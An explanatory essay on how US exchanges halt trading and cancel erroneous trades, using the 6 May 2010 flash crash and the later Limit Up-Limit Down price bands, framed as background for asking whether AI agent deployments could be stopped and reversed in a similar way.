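# The Conditions That Let Markets Halt and Reverse Flash Events, and Whether AI Deployments Share Them

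## What it takes to stop a market and undo its trades

A flash event is a large price move, driven mostly by automated orders, that begins and largely ends within minutes. The best-known one happened in the United States on 6 May 2010, when share indices lost more than 5% in about five minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as fast. Exchanges can often stop trading while prices are still falling and afterwards void some of the trades, so that neither side owes anything. Traders call voiding a trade "busting" or "breaking" it.

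Companies now let many other kinds of software act at similar speed, including pricing programs in online shops, control systems on power grids, and AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to take actions such as sending messages or buying things. When that software goes wrong, people will want to stop it and undo what it did, as exchanges do when they halt a market and reverse its trades. Whether they can depends on what lets exchanges do this, which is mostly the ordinary mechanics of a trade.

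### From order to settlement

Suppose an investor wants to sell 1,000 shares in a company whose shares last traded at $40. Her broker sends the order to a venue, meaning any place where people trade, such as an exchange or a private platform. The venue keeps an order book, a list of waiting offers to buy and sell. She can place a limit order, which sets the lowest price she will accept and can wait in the book. If she wants to sell immediately, she can place a market order, which the venue matches against the waiting bids, starting with the highest, until all her shares are sold.

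Say the waiting bids are 100 shares at $40.00, 300 at $39.90, 500 at $39.50, 200 at $30.00 and 1,000 at one cent. Her order to sell 1,000 shares uses up the top three bids and half of the fourth. She gets an average of $38.72 a share, only $1.28 below the top bid, but the last price on the public record is now $30.

A second investor has left a stop-loss order with his broker to sell 200 shares if the price falls to $35. The $30 trade triggers it, and it becomes a market order. His first 100 shares sell for $30 each and the other 100 for one cent each, though nothing has happened to the company. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and Securities and Exchange Commission, lists a chain reaction of stop-loss orders among its hypotheses for that day's worst prices.

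The one-cent bid comes from a market maker, a firm that offers both to buy and to sell and profits from the gap between the two prices. Exchange rules in 2010 required registered market makers to keep both a buy and a sell quote in the book at all times, but generally did not specify the price. A firm that wanted to leave the market could therefore bid a penny and still comply. Traders call these stub quotes, and nobody expects them to trade.

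After the match, the trade exists, but no money or shares have moved. The venue sends the details to a clearing house, which for US shares is the National Securities Clearing Corporation. According to *The Lifecycle of a Trade*, from its parent company DTCC, the clearing house steps between the two sides and guarantees the trade if either firm fails. It also nets each firm's trades, so a broker whose customers bought 10,000 shares and sold 9,800 is due 200. Finally, at settlement, a central depository moves the shares by changing entries in its own books, and each firm makes or receives one net payment at the end of the day (SEC, 2022).

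### Halting and reversing

A halt prevents further trades, while a reversal removes the effects of trades that have already happened. A market can easily have one without the other, though people tend to confuse them.

If the venue in the order book example had paused for a few seconds after the $30 trade, buyers might have noticed a $40 share on offer at $30 and sent in bids, and the second investor would probably have escaped the one-cent sale. The first investor's sale at $30 would still stand. If there were no pause but an official voided the one-cent trade that evening, the second investor would get his 100 shares back and return the dollar. But nobody would have stopped the fall while it was happening, and anyone who panicked and sold at $31 would keep the loss.

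Reversing trades can also cause losses that halting avoids. Suppose the market maker who bought those 100 shares for a dollar had resold them at $38 each within the minute. If the official voids the one-cent trade and lets the $38 trade stand, the market maker must still deliver 100 shares that it will no longer receive. With the price back at $40, it must pay $4,000 to replace shares it sold for $3,800. The longer an official waits to void a trade, the more later trades depend on it.

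Markets have operated with the power to halt trading but not to cancel trades. Until April 1990 the US dealers' association, the NASD, could not cancel a trade, however obvious the mistake. NASD's *SEC Approves Amendments To Rule On Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (1998) describes one of the complaints that led to the change, about a trade that had gone through 10 points away from the best quote and that the firm on the other side refused to give up. On 6 May 2010, by contrast, US share exchanges cancelled a large number of trades although the fall never triggered the market-wide halt.

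The Chicago futures exchange CME designed its trading halt and its cancellation rule to work together. It sets a range around the current price within which it will not cancel trades. In 2010 this was six points either way for its main share-index future. Trading pauses automatically when a run of stop-loss orders would push the price outside that range. The pause therefore starts at the point where trades would become eligible for cancellation, and if it works, it leaves few trades to cancel.

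### Five conditions

To stop a market, someone must be able to halt trading on every venue where the security trades. This was simple when one exchange handled most trades. But the New York Stock Exchange's share of trading in its own listed companies fell from 79.1% in 2005 to 25.1% in 2009, according to the CFTC and SEC staff. By then, US shares also traded on about 32 "dark pools" (private platforms that do not display their orders) and inside more than 200 brokerage firms. If only one venue pauses, orders can move to another with fewer buyers. Today, the exchange that lists a US company can halt trading in its shares on all venues. *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, a rule of FINRA, which supervises US brokers, requires an officer to void any trade that a technical fault allows during such a halt, whatever its price.

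Undoing a trade requires a measure of error that everyone shares, and markets use price. Under its rule, FINRA compares a trade with a reference price, normally the last sale anywhere in the market just before it, and voids the trade if the gap reaches a set percentage.

| Reference price or event | Normal trading hours | Outside normal hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Above $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
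| Above $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

An evening sale of a $40 share at $36 or less is therefore clearly erroneous, and a sale at $36.50 stands. (In normal hours these percentages now matter only for shares not covered by price bands, the upper and lower limits that block most stray trades beforehand.) Applying the table also takes judgment, because someone always has to choose the reference price. After a share split the last sale is meaningless as a reference, so FINRA works out a theoretical value from the split ratio. When 20 or more securities go wrong together, FINRA and the exchanges have to agree on an earlier moment whose prices they still trust.

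The data have to reach everyone at once. US venues report every completed share trade to a public record, including trades in dark pools and inside brokerage firms, so an official and both parties can look at the same price at the same time. The record shows much less about causes. In 2010 it left out all orders below the best bid and above the best offer, which were most of the orders in the market, and the New York exchange could take ten days to supply order records on request. SEC staff had to line up clocks from dozens of sources to reconstruct an hour with over 17 million trades. Price may be most useful because the exchanges could cancel trades on it alone, without waiting to learn why anything had happened.

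Fourth, the market needs an agreed test for a clearly erroneous trade before one occurs. FINRA's *11891. General* defines one as a trade with an obvious error in any term, such as the price, the number of shares or the identity of the security, and warns that a firm's bare assertion that it made a mistake may not be enough. Firms also need a deadline for complaining, because without one they can shift their market losses to the other party. The NASD's 1990 rule let a firm complain at any time during the trading day, and some firms used it to escape trades that were sound when they made them. A firm could trade at 10:00, watch the market until 5:00 and then claim an error if the price had moved against it. Others filed a complaint and withdrew it when the price turned in their favour. From 1998 the NASD gave firms 30 minutes to complain, with slightly longer for trades at the opening, and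 let nobody withdraw a complaint without the other side's consent.

Deciding after the fact which trades to void creates its own problems. In 2010 the exchanges voided trades 60% or more away from the earlier price, and according to a federal notice on Justia (2010), the process was not clear or transparent enough to traders. For a $40 share, the cutoff would be $16, so an investor who sold for a cent would get the shares back, but one who sold at $16.10 would not.

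The fifth condition is delay before settlement, which nobody designed for this purpose. US share trades settled in one day in the 1920s. The delay grew to five days over the century as the number of investors and the volume of processing exceeded what the system could handle, and regulators have been shortening it since the early 1990s. It was three business days in May 2010, and the SEC (2017) cut it to two from September 2017. It has been one business day since 28 May 2024, so shares that an investor sells on Monday settle on Tuesday, according to the SEC's *New “T+1” Settlement Cycle*.

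Until a trade settles, it is an entry in a ledger, and cancelling it means striking it out before the clearing house adds up what each firm owes. After settlement, cancelling it means getting shares and cash back from people who may have sold or spent them, or may refuse to return them. In 2010 the clearing house handled the mass of cancelled trades by delaying its end-of-day processing. Trades from that Thursday were not due to settle until the following Tuesday. One FINRA provision covers errors that run over several days because of wrong information about a share issue. It lets an officer void all the affected trades except those that have reached their settlement date. For ordinary errors, FINRA usually acts within about 30 minutes, and by the start of the next trading day at the latest. Trades now settle in one day, so that final deadline falls on the settlement day, only hours before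 the money moves.

Regulators shortened the gap between trade and settlement because either firm can fail while a trade waits. A 1992 task force on settlement reform put the case as "time equals risk" and added that a shorter cycle brings problems to light sooner. The legal scholar Nydia Remolina, in ECGI's *Leveraging Technology for Capital Markets Development*, writes that the clearing house's safety deposits fell by about $3 billion, or 23%, after the 2024 change. Some markets now offer instant settlement, which removes the gap by exchanging shares and payment at the same moment. Remolina worries that a court might later unwind billions in these trades because the law does not yet protect them as final. SIFMA's *The Future of Markets* (2026), from the US securities industry's trade association, objects that firms would have to find the full cash for every trade, whereas netting can, by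 its estimate, cut the cash that moves by 98%. SIFMA's members have a stake in the present system, but the arithmetic is sound. The paper's list of activities that need a lag includes share lending and splitting large orders among clients, but it omits cancelling bad trades, even though instant settlement would remove the easiest time to do that.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow supplied the standard theory of why such margins of time matter. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the near-meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that some systems will have serious accidents whatever their operators do. He called these accidents "normal" because the system's own characteristics make unexpected interactions of failures inevitable, according to RealClearMarkets' *Internet Makes Financial Accidents Normal* (2012). The two characteristics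 he named are interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in "unfamiliar sequences, or unplanned and unexpected sequences", which operators cannot see or cannot understand in time. A tightly coupled system lacks slack, so one part's output feeds straight into the next and a failure spreads before anyone can step in. A complex system with slack will still surprise people, but they get time to work out what is happening. Perrow also doubted safety devices, because each one adds parts that can interact in new ways and can make operators overconfident.

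*Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) applies this to markets, drawing on 189 interviews with market participants and fieldwork at a London trading firm. Min and Borch found both characteristics. Thousands of firms trade across linked venues without seeing one another's strategies, and their programs read the same order books and react within millionths of a second or less. Min and Borch also agree with Perrow about safety devices. They argue that in 2010 many firms' programs prudently shut down when the data looked unreliable, which removed buyers from the market.

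Their evidence comes from interpreting events and interviews, so it cannot show how much of any crash came from coupling. They are also a little hard on halts. By their own account, prices recovered after the five-second pause in futures, which stopped all trading in that contract, while the New York exchange's pauses, which affected only one venue among many, did nothing to help. This is evidence from a single afternoon, but it suggests that slack works when all the parties get it at the same time and can do harm when only some of them do.

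A rival school of researchers studies "high-reliability organisations" such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and holds that good practice can prevent accidents for very long periods. Min and Borch want trading firms to adopt those practices, but they note that a firm can make itself safer by leaving the market just when others most need it to stay. They also cite estimates that about fourteen small flash crashes occur on an average US trading day. Most pass without a halt, a cancelled trade or much notice.

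## 6 May 2010: a five-second pause and 20,761 cancelled trades

On Thursday 6 May 2010, investors were worried about Greek government debt, and by 2:00 p.m. in New York the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, had lost 1.5% since the morning. Shortly after 2:40 the main share indices fell more than 5% in about five minutes, then gained more than 5% in the next ten. Index futures, which are contracts whose value follows a share index, fell and recovered along with the shares. Futures and shares traded under very different arrangements, so the afternoon serves as a rough natural experiment in how to stop a market. The comparison is imperfect because many of the same firms were trading in both markets and each market was reacting to the other.

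Most of the figures below come from the preliminary report that CFTC and SEC staff published twelve days after the crash.

### Futures: one exchange

The E-mini S&P 500 was the most heavily traded index future. It follows an index of 500 large US companies and gains or loses $50 for every point. Each futures contract trades on only one exchange, and this one traded only on CME's electronic system, so when CME stops trading in it, sellers can't sell it elsewhere.

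The E-mini fell from 1,113 points at 2:40 to 1,056 five minutes later. The fall was steepest at the end. At 2:45:27 several traders sold 1,100 contracts within half a second, and the price dropped 12.75 points. The gap between the best bid and the best offer, normally a quarter of a point, widened to 6.5 points. At 2:45:28 CME's Stop Logic safeguard paused trading for five seconds.

Stop Logic is the pause that CME pairs with its six-point "no-bust range". CME's system holds traders' stop-loss orders, so it can work out which of them a trade would set off and how far the price would then fall. If the last trade is at 1,070 and filling the waiting stop-loss orders would take the price to 1,061, the nine-point drop is outside the range, so the system stops matching trades. For five seconds traders can enter, change or withdraw orders, but no trades execute. Trading resumes if the next trade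 would then be within six points of the last one. Otherwise, the pause lasts another five seconds. On 6 May trading reopened after one five-second pause, and 1,753 contracts changed hands at 1,056.75.

CME's system also rejected any order priced more than 12 points from the last trade. It turned each triggered stop-loss order into a limit order, by default three points below the trigger, so that the order could not sell at just any price. But the 12-point band moves with the last trade price, so a long enough run of sales can carry it down any distance, and only a pause interrupts that decline.

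CME cancelled no E-mini trades that day, and nobody asked it to. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) cites this as evidence that the futures market stayed orderly, and contrasts it with the many share trades that "remained unsettled" on 10 May. The comparison is unfair to the share market, because no share trade from that Thursday was due to settle until Tuesday 11 May. The lack of cancellations is also slightly weaker evidence than it seems. Under CME's rules, a trade within six points of the current price is not an error, however far the price has moved in five minutes, and the E-mini's 57-point fall came mostly in small steps. Someone who sold a contract at 1,056 had no grounds for complaint, even though the price reached 1,118 by 2:53 and they had missed out on $3,100.

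The evidence that the pause helped is mixed. In a statement of 1 October 2010, CME Group credited it with giving traders time to put in the orders that led to the recovery. CME Group was praising its own product, but the staff also found that buy and sell orders were closer to balance after the pause. However, traders told the staff that several of the most active accounts stopped trading within seconds of the pause and did not return until later. The gap between bids and offers stayed unusually wide for some minutes and was back to normal by about 2:50:40. Because the pause came at the lowest point of the day, the timing of the rebound alone doesn't show that the pause caused it.

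Stop Logic had already paused share-index futures 28 times since the start of 2007, 13 of them in the E-mini. CME originally built it for thin night-time trading, but it was triggered 18 times in 2008, mostly during the financial crisis. The staff listed the date and time of each pause but did not compare what prices did afterwards. That comparison would have been a better test of the pauses' effect than 6 May alone.

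### Shares: many venues

US share markets had a halt that covered every venue, but the Dow did not fall far enough on 6 May to trigger it. The thresholds were falls of 10%, 20% and 30% from the previous day's close, and the Dow's low was about 9% down. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading at 2:45 p.m., because regulators had decided in 1998 that this threshold should not apply after 2:30, so that the market could close normally. The Dow would have had to be down 20%.

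No rule halted trading across all venues when a single company's shares fell. The New York Stock Exchange had its own slowdown mechanism, called "liquidity replenishment points". The exchange's computer set limits above and below the last price, for example 40 cents either way on a $20 share, and reset them every 30 seconds. If a trade would have reached a limit, automatic trading in that direction stopped. A designated market maker, the firm responsible for that share on the exchange, then looked for more orders and set a reopening price by hand. This often took a fraction of a second, but in a volatile market it could take a minute or more.

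During a slowdown, the New York Stock Exchange marked its price as not immediately available. Federal rules normally forbid a venue to trade at a worse price than another venue is showing, but they protect only prices that can be traded on immediately by computer. Brokers and other exchanges could therefore bypass New York and sell for less elsewhere. Between 2:30 and 3:00 p.m., the exchange slowed trading in about 1,000 securities for more than a second each.

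Accenture, a consulting company, was trading at about $42 at 2:00 p.m. By CME Group's timings, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in its shares at 2:46:10. At 2:47:47 the best bid on any exchange was still around $30, but seven seconds later it was one cent. Trades went through at one cent until 2:48:01. Within a single second, some sellers got more than $30 a share and others got one cent. The price then recovered within seconds.

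The penny bids were stub quotes. Exchanges once required market makers' quotes to be reasonably related to the market price. They asked the SEC to let them drop the rule, arguing that competition and faster trading had made it pointless, and the SEC approved Nasdaq's request in October 2007. On 6 May, 7,416 of the trades that exchanges later cancelled had gone through at five cents or less. Stub quotes to sell were filled too, and someone bought shares in the auction house Sotheby's, worth about $32 at 2:00, for $99,999.9999 each.

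One exchange, BATS, did not refresh stub quotes once they had traded. It handled about 16% of share trades between 2:40 and 3:00 and had about 5% of the day's cancelled trades, while Nasdaq handled 28% of share trades and had 59% of the cancelled ones. The staff called BATS's policy one possible explanation for the difference. Both exchanges also cut off any part of a market order that would trade more than about 5% away from the best national price when the order arrived. That limit protects a seller while the best bid is $40 but does little once the best bid is a cent.

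### Did the New York slowdown help?

Critics argued that the slowdown made the crash worse because impatient sellers bypassed the New York exchange for venues with fewer buyers, and the shares fell further than they otherwise would have. Defenders replied that it brought in buyers who absorbed some of the selling. They could also point out that the exchange handled over a million trades between 2:40 and 3:00 without having to cancel any.

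The exchange's clean record is its defenders' best evidence, but it proves little. An exchange that pushes its sellers elsewhere will also have a clean record, because the bad trades happen on other exchanges.

CME Group, which sided with the critics, gave three examples, but the timing fits their theory in only two. New York slowed trading in the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52, and the price bottomed at 2:47:15. It slowed trading in Accenture at 2:46:10, and the price bottomed at 2:47:54. But 3M, a manufacturer, hit its low at 2:45:47, nearly five minutes before the time CME Group gives for its slowdown. Unless there was an earlier slowdown in 3M that CME Group didn't list, that example counts against the theory.

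A bigger problem for the critics is that nearly 83% of the securities with cancelled trades did not trade on the New York exchange, which handled only companies listed there, so the slowdown could not have affected them directly. It may have hurt Accenture, but it can't be the main reason that a few hundred securities fell by more than half.

Lee, Cheng and Koh used simulations in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the “Flash Crash”* and sided with the critics. In earlier work they had built an artificial market where computer agents act as a market maker, several kinds of trend-follower, and investors who place random orders. Once the share of trend-followers passed a threshold somewhere between 60% and 80%, orders piled up on one side and prices became erratic. Changing the rules during trading tended to do more harm than good, because the agents had to adjust both when the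 new rule arrived and when it lapsed. Lee and colleagues concluded that slowdowns starting at different times in different places had probably driven buyers away on 6 May.

Their simulated prices statistically resemble that day's futures prices, but this is fairly weak evidence for a particular cause, since other mechanisms could produce similar numbers. Stop Logic also changed the rules in the middle of trading, and the market recovered after it. One plausible reason for the difference is that sellers of the E-mini could not sell that contract elsewhere. They did have substitutes, as Lee and colleagues note, because shares kept trading during the five seconds. Even so, according to CME Group, the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 turned upwards at about the same moment as the future.

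The recovery in the index did not protect individual securities. Exchanges later cancelled only 91 trades made between 2:40 and 2:45, while the indices were falling, but 11,446 from the next five minutes and 4,703 from the five after that. At 2:55:32, ten minutes after the futures began to recover, a Vanguard fund that holds almost the whole US share market traded at 15 cents, down from about $57 at 2:00. A pause in one market apparently does little for securities in another that market makers have already left.

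### Choosing 60% after the event

When errors affected several exchanges at once, the exchanges could raise the usual thresholds of 3%, 5% or 10% to help them agree, and the rules did not specify how high. They customarily held a conference call. Each exchange could still make its own decision, but traders generally could not appeal a joint ruling.

After the crash, the exchanges and FINRA decided to cancel trades priced at least 60% away from the security's last trade at or before 2:40 p.m. For ordinary errors in one or a few securities, they typically used a threshold between 10% and 20%. Investors trading at 2:47 therefore could not have known which of their trades would stand, and might reasonably have guessed that any trade a third below the earlier price would be cancelled.

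The exchanges and FINRA cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities. The shares in those trades would have been worth $212.4 million at 2:40 prices. Over the previous five weeks, cancellations had averaged about 118 a day, excluding FINRA's. Of the roughly 7.3 million trades made between 2:40 and 3:00, 18,251 were cancelled, or about one in 400.

Exchange-traded funds accounted for 227 of the 326 securities. These funds hold a basket of shares or other assets, and their own shares trade on an exchange. Their price normally stays close to the value of the basket because traders can buy whichever is cheaper and exchange it for the other. One of the staff's hypotheses was that market makers stopped trading the funds because they could not hedge while prices in the basket were swinging sharply. Another was that two exchanges had stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, where almost all such funds had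 their main listing, because it was slow to respond. The staff doubted that this explained much, since brokers could still reach Arca directly.

If a share was worth $40 at 2:40, an investor who sold 100 shares at the $16 cutoff had the sale voided and got back shares that were soon worth about $4,000 again. An investor who sold 100 at $17 kept the $1,700 and was $2,300 worse off. The usual threshold of 10% to 20% would have put the cutoff between $32 and $36, and both investors would have had their shares back. The staff put the threshold at 60% or more, but CME Group reported that Nasdaq would void trades *more than* 60% away, in which case the sale at exactly $16 would stand.

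The case for 60% is stronger than it first appears. The staff sorted the trades made below the 2:40 price by how far below it they were.

| Fall from the 2:40 price | Trades | Shares sold | Sellers received | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 4,912,125 | 1,324 million | $37.4 billion | Stood |
| 10% to 20% | 63,890 | 22.2 million | $522 million | Stood |
| 20% to 40% | 19,035 | 6.4 million | $116 million | Stood |
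| 40% to 60% | 4,201 | 1.2 million | $18 million | Stood |
| Over 60% | 14,473 | 4.5 million | $8 million | Void |

(The staff left trades with unreliable times out of this count, which is probably why the bottom row is smaller than the number of low-priced trades that exchanges cancelled.)

Of the 14,473 trades in the bottom row, 11,510 were more than 90% down. Most trades were either within a tolerable distance of the old price or close to zero. Lowering the cancellation threshold from 60% to 50% would have cancelled only 1,682 more trades, while lowering it to 10% would have cancelled about 87,000 more. The 60% threshold therefore separated the stub-quote trades from the others fairly cleanly, and the exchanges did not have to rule on tens of thousands of trades that might have been real reactions to a falling market. The staff did not explain the figure, so it isn't clear that the exchanges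 chose it for this reason.

The main complaint was about timing, and the regulators and CME Group agreed on it. The staff asked for a process with objective standards, and in October CME Group called for uniform standards set in advance. By then, new procedures for cancelling trades had been on trial since September, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, and a circuit breaker pilot had begun in June.

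### Who lost

The people with the clearest grievance sold at 10% to 60% below 2:40 prices. They sold about 30 million shares for $656 million, according to the table. At 2:40 prices, those shares would have been worth $107 million to $210 million more, depending on where in each band the trades fell. This is a rough estimate of the losses that the 60% rule left uncorrected. It may overstate the harm, because some of these sellers had probably bought at similar prices moments earlier, but it is of the same order as the $212.4 million in shares that the exchanges dealt with.

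Procter & Gamble fell from above $60 to $39.37 in about three and a half minutes and was back above $60 about a minute later. The 36% drop was well short of the cancellation threshold, and the exchanges cancelled no trades in any Dow company. Someone whose stop-loss order sold 100 shares at the bottom received $3,937 for shares that had been worth about $6,165 at 2:40, and the buyer kept them at that price.

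Some buyers lost money too. For example, a trading firm might see an index fund, worth $50 at 2:40, on offer at $19 a few minutes later. It buys 10,000 shares and hedges by selling nine E-mini contracts at 1,070, which are worth about as much as the shares should be at that index level. The exchange then voids the fund purchase because $19 is more than 60% down, but the futures sale stands. If the firm closes it at 1,118, it loses 48 points on nine contracts at $50 a point, or $21,600, even though it bought when the market needed buyers.

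Lee and colleagues thought the cancellations would worry market makers who might otherwise step in during the next crash. They attribute the cancellations to the New York exchange, which cancelled no trades, but their argument applies equally to Nasdaq. They offer no data on whether market makers later held back. The 60% line reduces this worry, since a firm that bought at half price kept its trades. But firms learned where the line was only afterwards, and a buyer deciding during the crash would have had to allow for a line of 10% or 20%.

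The cancellations rescued some traders who were not small investors with stop-loss orders. Short sales, in which the seller does not own the shares and has to borrow them, made up about 70% of the cancelled trades at five cents or less between 2:45 and 2:50, and about 90% between 2:50 and 2:55. If a short sale of 100 Accenture shares for a dollar had stood, the seller would have needed about $4,000 to replace them. Lee and colleagues observe that no experienced person would knowingly short a share at almost zero, since its price can hardly fall further, and they infer that some of these orders were automatic. The records do not show who placed them. If some came from trading firms' programs, then voiding the trades spared those firms losses caused by their own software.

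### Clearing and settlement

The cancellations caused the clearing system very little trouble beyond the late finish on Thursday evening. The clearing house for share options finished only slightly later than usual. Sharp price moves had increased the safety deposits that members owed, and every member paid on time on Friday morning.

The small number of cancelled trades helped. The exchanges cancelled trades covering 5.6 million shares, about three in every 10,000 of the 19.4 billion traded that day. With a 10% threshold, they would have had to cancel perhaps five times as many trades, still a tiny share of the day's total. There is no evidence in the record that clearing capacity forced them to choose 60%.

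CME's clearing house had no cancelled futures trades to process. Each day it sets a closing price for every contract, collects cash from members who have lost money and pays it to those who have gained. For 6 May these payments came to $4.07 billion, and all of them arrived on time. Daily settlement turns a futures loss into a cash payment almost at once, whereas a share trade in 2010 took three business days to settle. This made it harder for CME than for the share exchanges to reverse a large number of trades later, and so more important to stop bad trades beforehand.

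### Finding out what had happened

Share prices were public throughout, so the staff could quickly dismiss at least one rumour, the early reports that a huge mistaken order in Procter & Gamble had caused the crash. The company's shares began their steep fall at 2:44, about four minutes after the indices, so their fall could not have started the crash.

Regulators could not tell from prices who had been selling, or why. The futures regulator had the easier job because exchanges send it every futures trade, with account numbers, by the next day. Its staff could identify the ten most active accounts between 2:00 and 3:00 and see that nine had both bought and sold, while one had only sold. That account started selling at about 2:32, made up about 9% of trading volume while it was active, and was still selling at 2:51, well into the recovery.

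There was no such record for shares. The same investor could appear under different names at different brokers, and each exchange kept its own kind of file. The SEC was working through an estimated five to ten terabytes of data. On 18 May the staff still couldn't say whether buyers had begun to disappear before 2:40, because they were waiting for the exchanges' order books. The staff were planning a single audit trail for all share orders, which they hoped would supply most of this information immediately and the rest within days.

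According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the full findings came out on 30 September, nearly five months after the crash, and a joint advisory committee's recommendations followed on 18 February 2011. The findings drew attention to an asset manager that had sold 75,000 E-mini contracts as a hedge, but people still disagreed about the cause. CME Group answered that this seller made up less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes, and that it had sold more than half its contracts while the price was rising. CME Group was defending a customer and its own market, but it also had the trading records.

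The exchanges cancelled trades based on price alone, without waiting for the reports. The share trades from 6 May were due to settle on 11 May, a week before even the preliminary report appeared.

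## Price bands after 2010 and their test on 24 August 2015

The US exchanges and FINRA responded to the 2010 crash mainly with a plan to prevent trades at extreme prices, such as a $40 share selling for a cent, so that nobody would have to decide that evening whether to cancel them. They filed the plan, known as Limit Up-Limit Down, with the SEC in April 2011. It puts price bands around nearly every US-listed share and moves them through the day. The SEC approved it as a trial in May 2012, trading under it began on 8 April 2013, and the SEC made it permanent in April 2019.

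### How the bands work

The plan's current text, in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), gives the method. Two data processors, which also publish quotes and trades from every venue, calculate the bands. For each share, the processor averages the prices of the trades made in the last five minutes. That average is the reference price, and the limits are:

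price band = reference price × (1 ± percentage)

The processor changes the reference price only when the latest average is at least 1% away from it, and each new reference price lasts at least 30 seconds. The band's percentage width depends on the share's tier and its previous closing price. Tier 1 contains the shares in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000 and the more heavily traded exchange-traded funds. Tier 2 contains almost everything else.

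| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less |

In the last 25 minutes of the day the percentages double, except for Tier 2 shares above $3. For leveraged funds, which aim to multiply an index's daily moves by two or three, the Tier 2 percentage is multiplied by the same number.

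A Tier 1 share with a reference price of $40 can therefore trade between $38 and $42, and a Tier 2 share between $36 and $44. (The worked example on the LULD Plan website measures the band from the previous day's close. In the plan itself, the close normally decides only which row of the table applies.)

The investor with 1,000 shares to sell faces an order book with bids for 900 shares between $39.50 and $40, 200 at $30 and 1,000 at one cent. If the share is in Tier 1, she sells 900 and stops, because $30 is below the $38 floor. The venue's own rules determine what happens to her last 100 shares. If it offers them at $38, the lowest price it may display, the best offer on any venue equals the floor and the share enters a "limit state". If buyers take all the shares offered at $38 or sellers withdraw them within 15 seconds, the limit state ends and the processor calculates new bands. Otherwise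 the exchange that lists the share must declare a five-minute pause.

During the pause, traders can still post bids and offers, but no shares trade. The listing exchange then holds an auction in which all matching orders trade at one price, which becomes the new reference price. The auction price can be outside the old band, so a company with bad news can still lose a third of its value in a morning, but buyers get several minutes' notice first. The second investor, who had a stop-loss order at $35, sells nothing unless the share reopens at or below that price.

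The bands follow the price, so a share can also fall a long way without a pause, as long as there are still buyers. The reference price is an average over trades, not over time. If thousands of trades are near $38 and only a few earlier ones were near $40, the average soon drops to about $38 and the floor moves to $36.10. The plan limits the speed of a fall much more than its size, but that is enough to prevent a collapse like Accenture's in 2010.

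In 2010, a seller slowed by the New York exchange could send the order to another venue. Now the same price bands apply to every exchange, dark pool and brokerage firm that executes trades, and when the listing exchange declares a pause, no venue may trade the share. If the processor publishes the bands late, a venue may calculate them from the same reference price. Someone can still leave a one-cent bid in the order book, but the processor marks it as a price at which nobody can trade.

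The *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) of the LULD Operating Committee, which consists of the exchanges and FINRA, lists 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, or about 43 pauses per trading day. Traders cleared the orders at the limit within 15 seconds in about eight out of nine limit states. About two thirds of the pauses were in Tier 2 companies priced at $3 or more, and 17% came in the first 15 minutes of trading, which make up 4% of the day. The committee sees no need to adjust the bands, but it is judging its own plan, and it doesn't report what prices did after each pause, so readers can't tell from the report whether the pauses helped.

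### Halting the whole market

Limit Up-Limit Down applies to one security at a time. The exchanges have a separate halt for market-wide falls, based on the S&P 500. When the index is 7% below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. These rules date from April 2013. A fall in the S&P 500 as large as the Dow's on 6 May 2010 would now trigger a halt.

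This halt is rare. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article for MIT's business school, reports that it took effect only once between 1988 and the start of 2020, on 27 October 1997. Falls in the S&P 500 then triggered it four times in ten days in March 2020, as the Covid pandemic began, each time at the first threshold.

### What exchanges can still cancel

Once they had the bands, the exchanges gave up most of their power to cancel trades during normal hours. TXSE's *Clearly Erroneous Execution Rules* (2026), a notice from the new Texas Stock Exchange, describes a rule that matches those of the other US share exchanges. A trade inside the bands stands. The exchange will review a trade only in these cases:

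- Limit Up-Limit Down does not cover the security.
- No bands were available at the time.
- A technical fault at the exchange let the trade through outside the bands.
- The trade took place after the listing exchange had declared a halt or pause.
- The reference price was itself wrong, after a share split or new issue, for example, or because trading resumed after a pause without an auction.

If price bands were missing, or a fault or a halt was involved, a trade can be cancelled when its price differs from the reference price by at least the plan's percentage. For a Tier 1 share with a reference price of $40, a sale at $38 or less is then clearly erroneous.

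The bands avoid most of the problems with the 60% threshold. Nobody has to choose a threshold after the event, and an investor is unlikely to sell a $40 share at $17. The bands also address Lee and colleagues' worry that the threat of cancellation would deter buyers in a crash, because a firm that buys at the $38 floor can be almost certain of keeping its shares.

The rule's drawback is that, in normal hours, it protects people only against bad prices and leaves firms responsible for their other mistakes. A trader who means to sell 1,000 shares but types 10,000 and sells them at an average of $38.50 has no claim, however obvious the mistake.

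### 24 August 2015

Share prices in the United States and abroad had been falling for days amid worries about a slowdown in China when US markets opened sharply lower on Monday 24 August 2015. The market-wide halt did not trigger, but trading in individual securities paused on a scale unseen in the two years since the plan began. That December, SEC staff published an 88-page research note about the events of 24 August.

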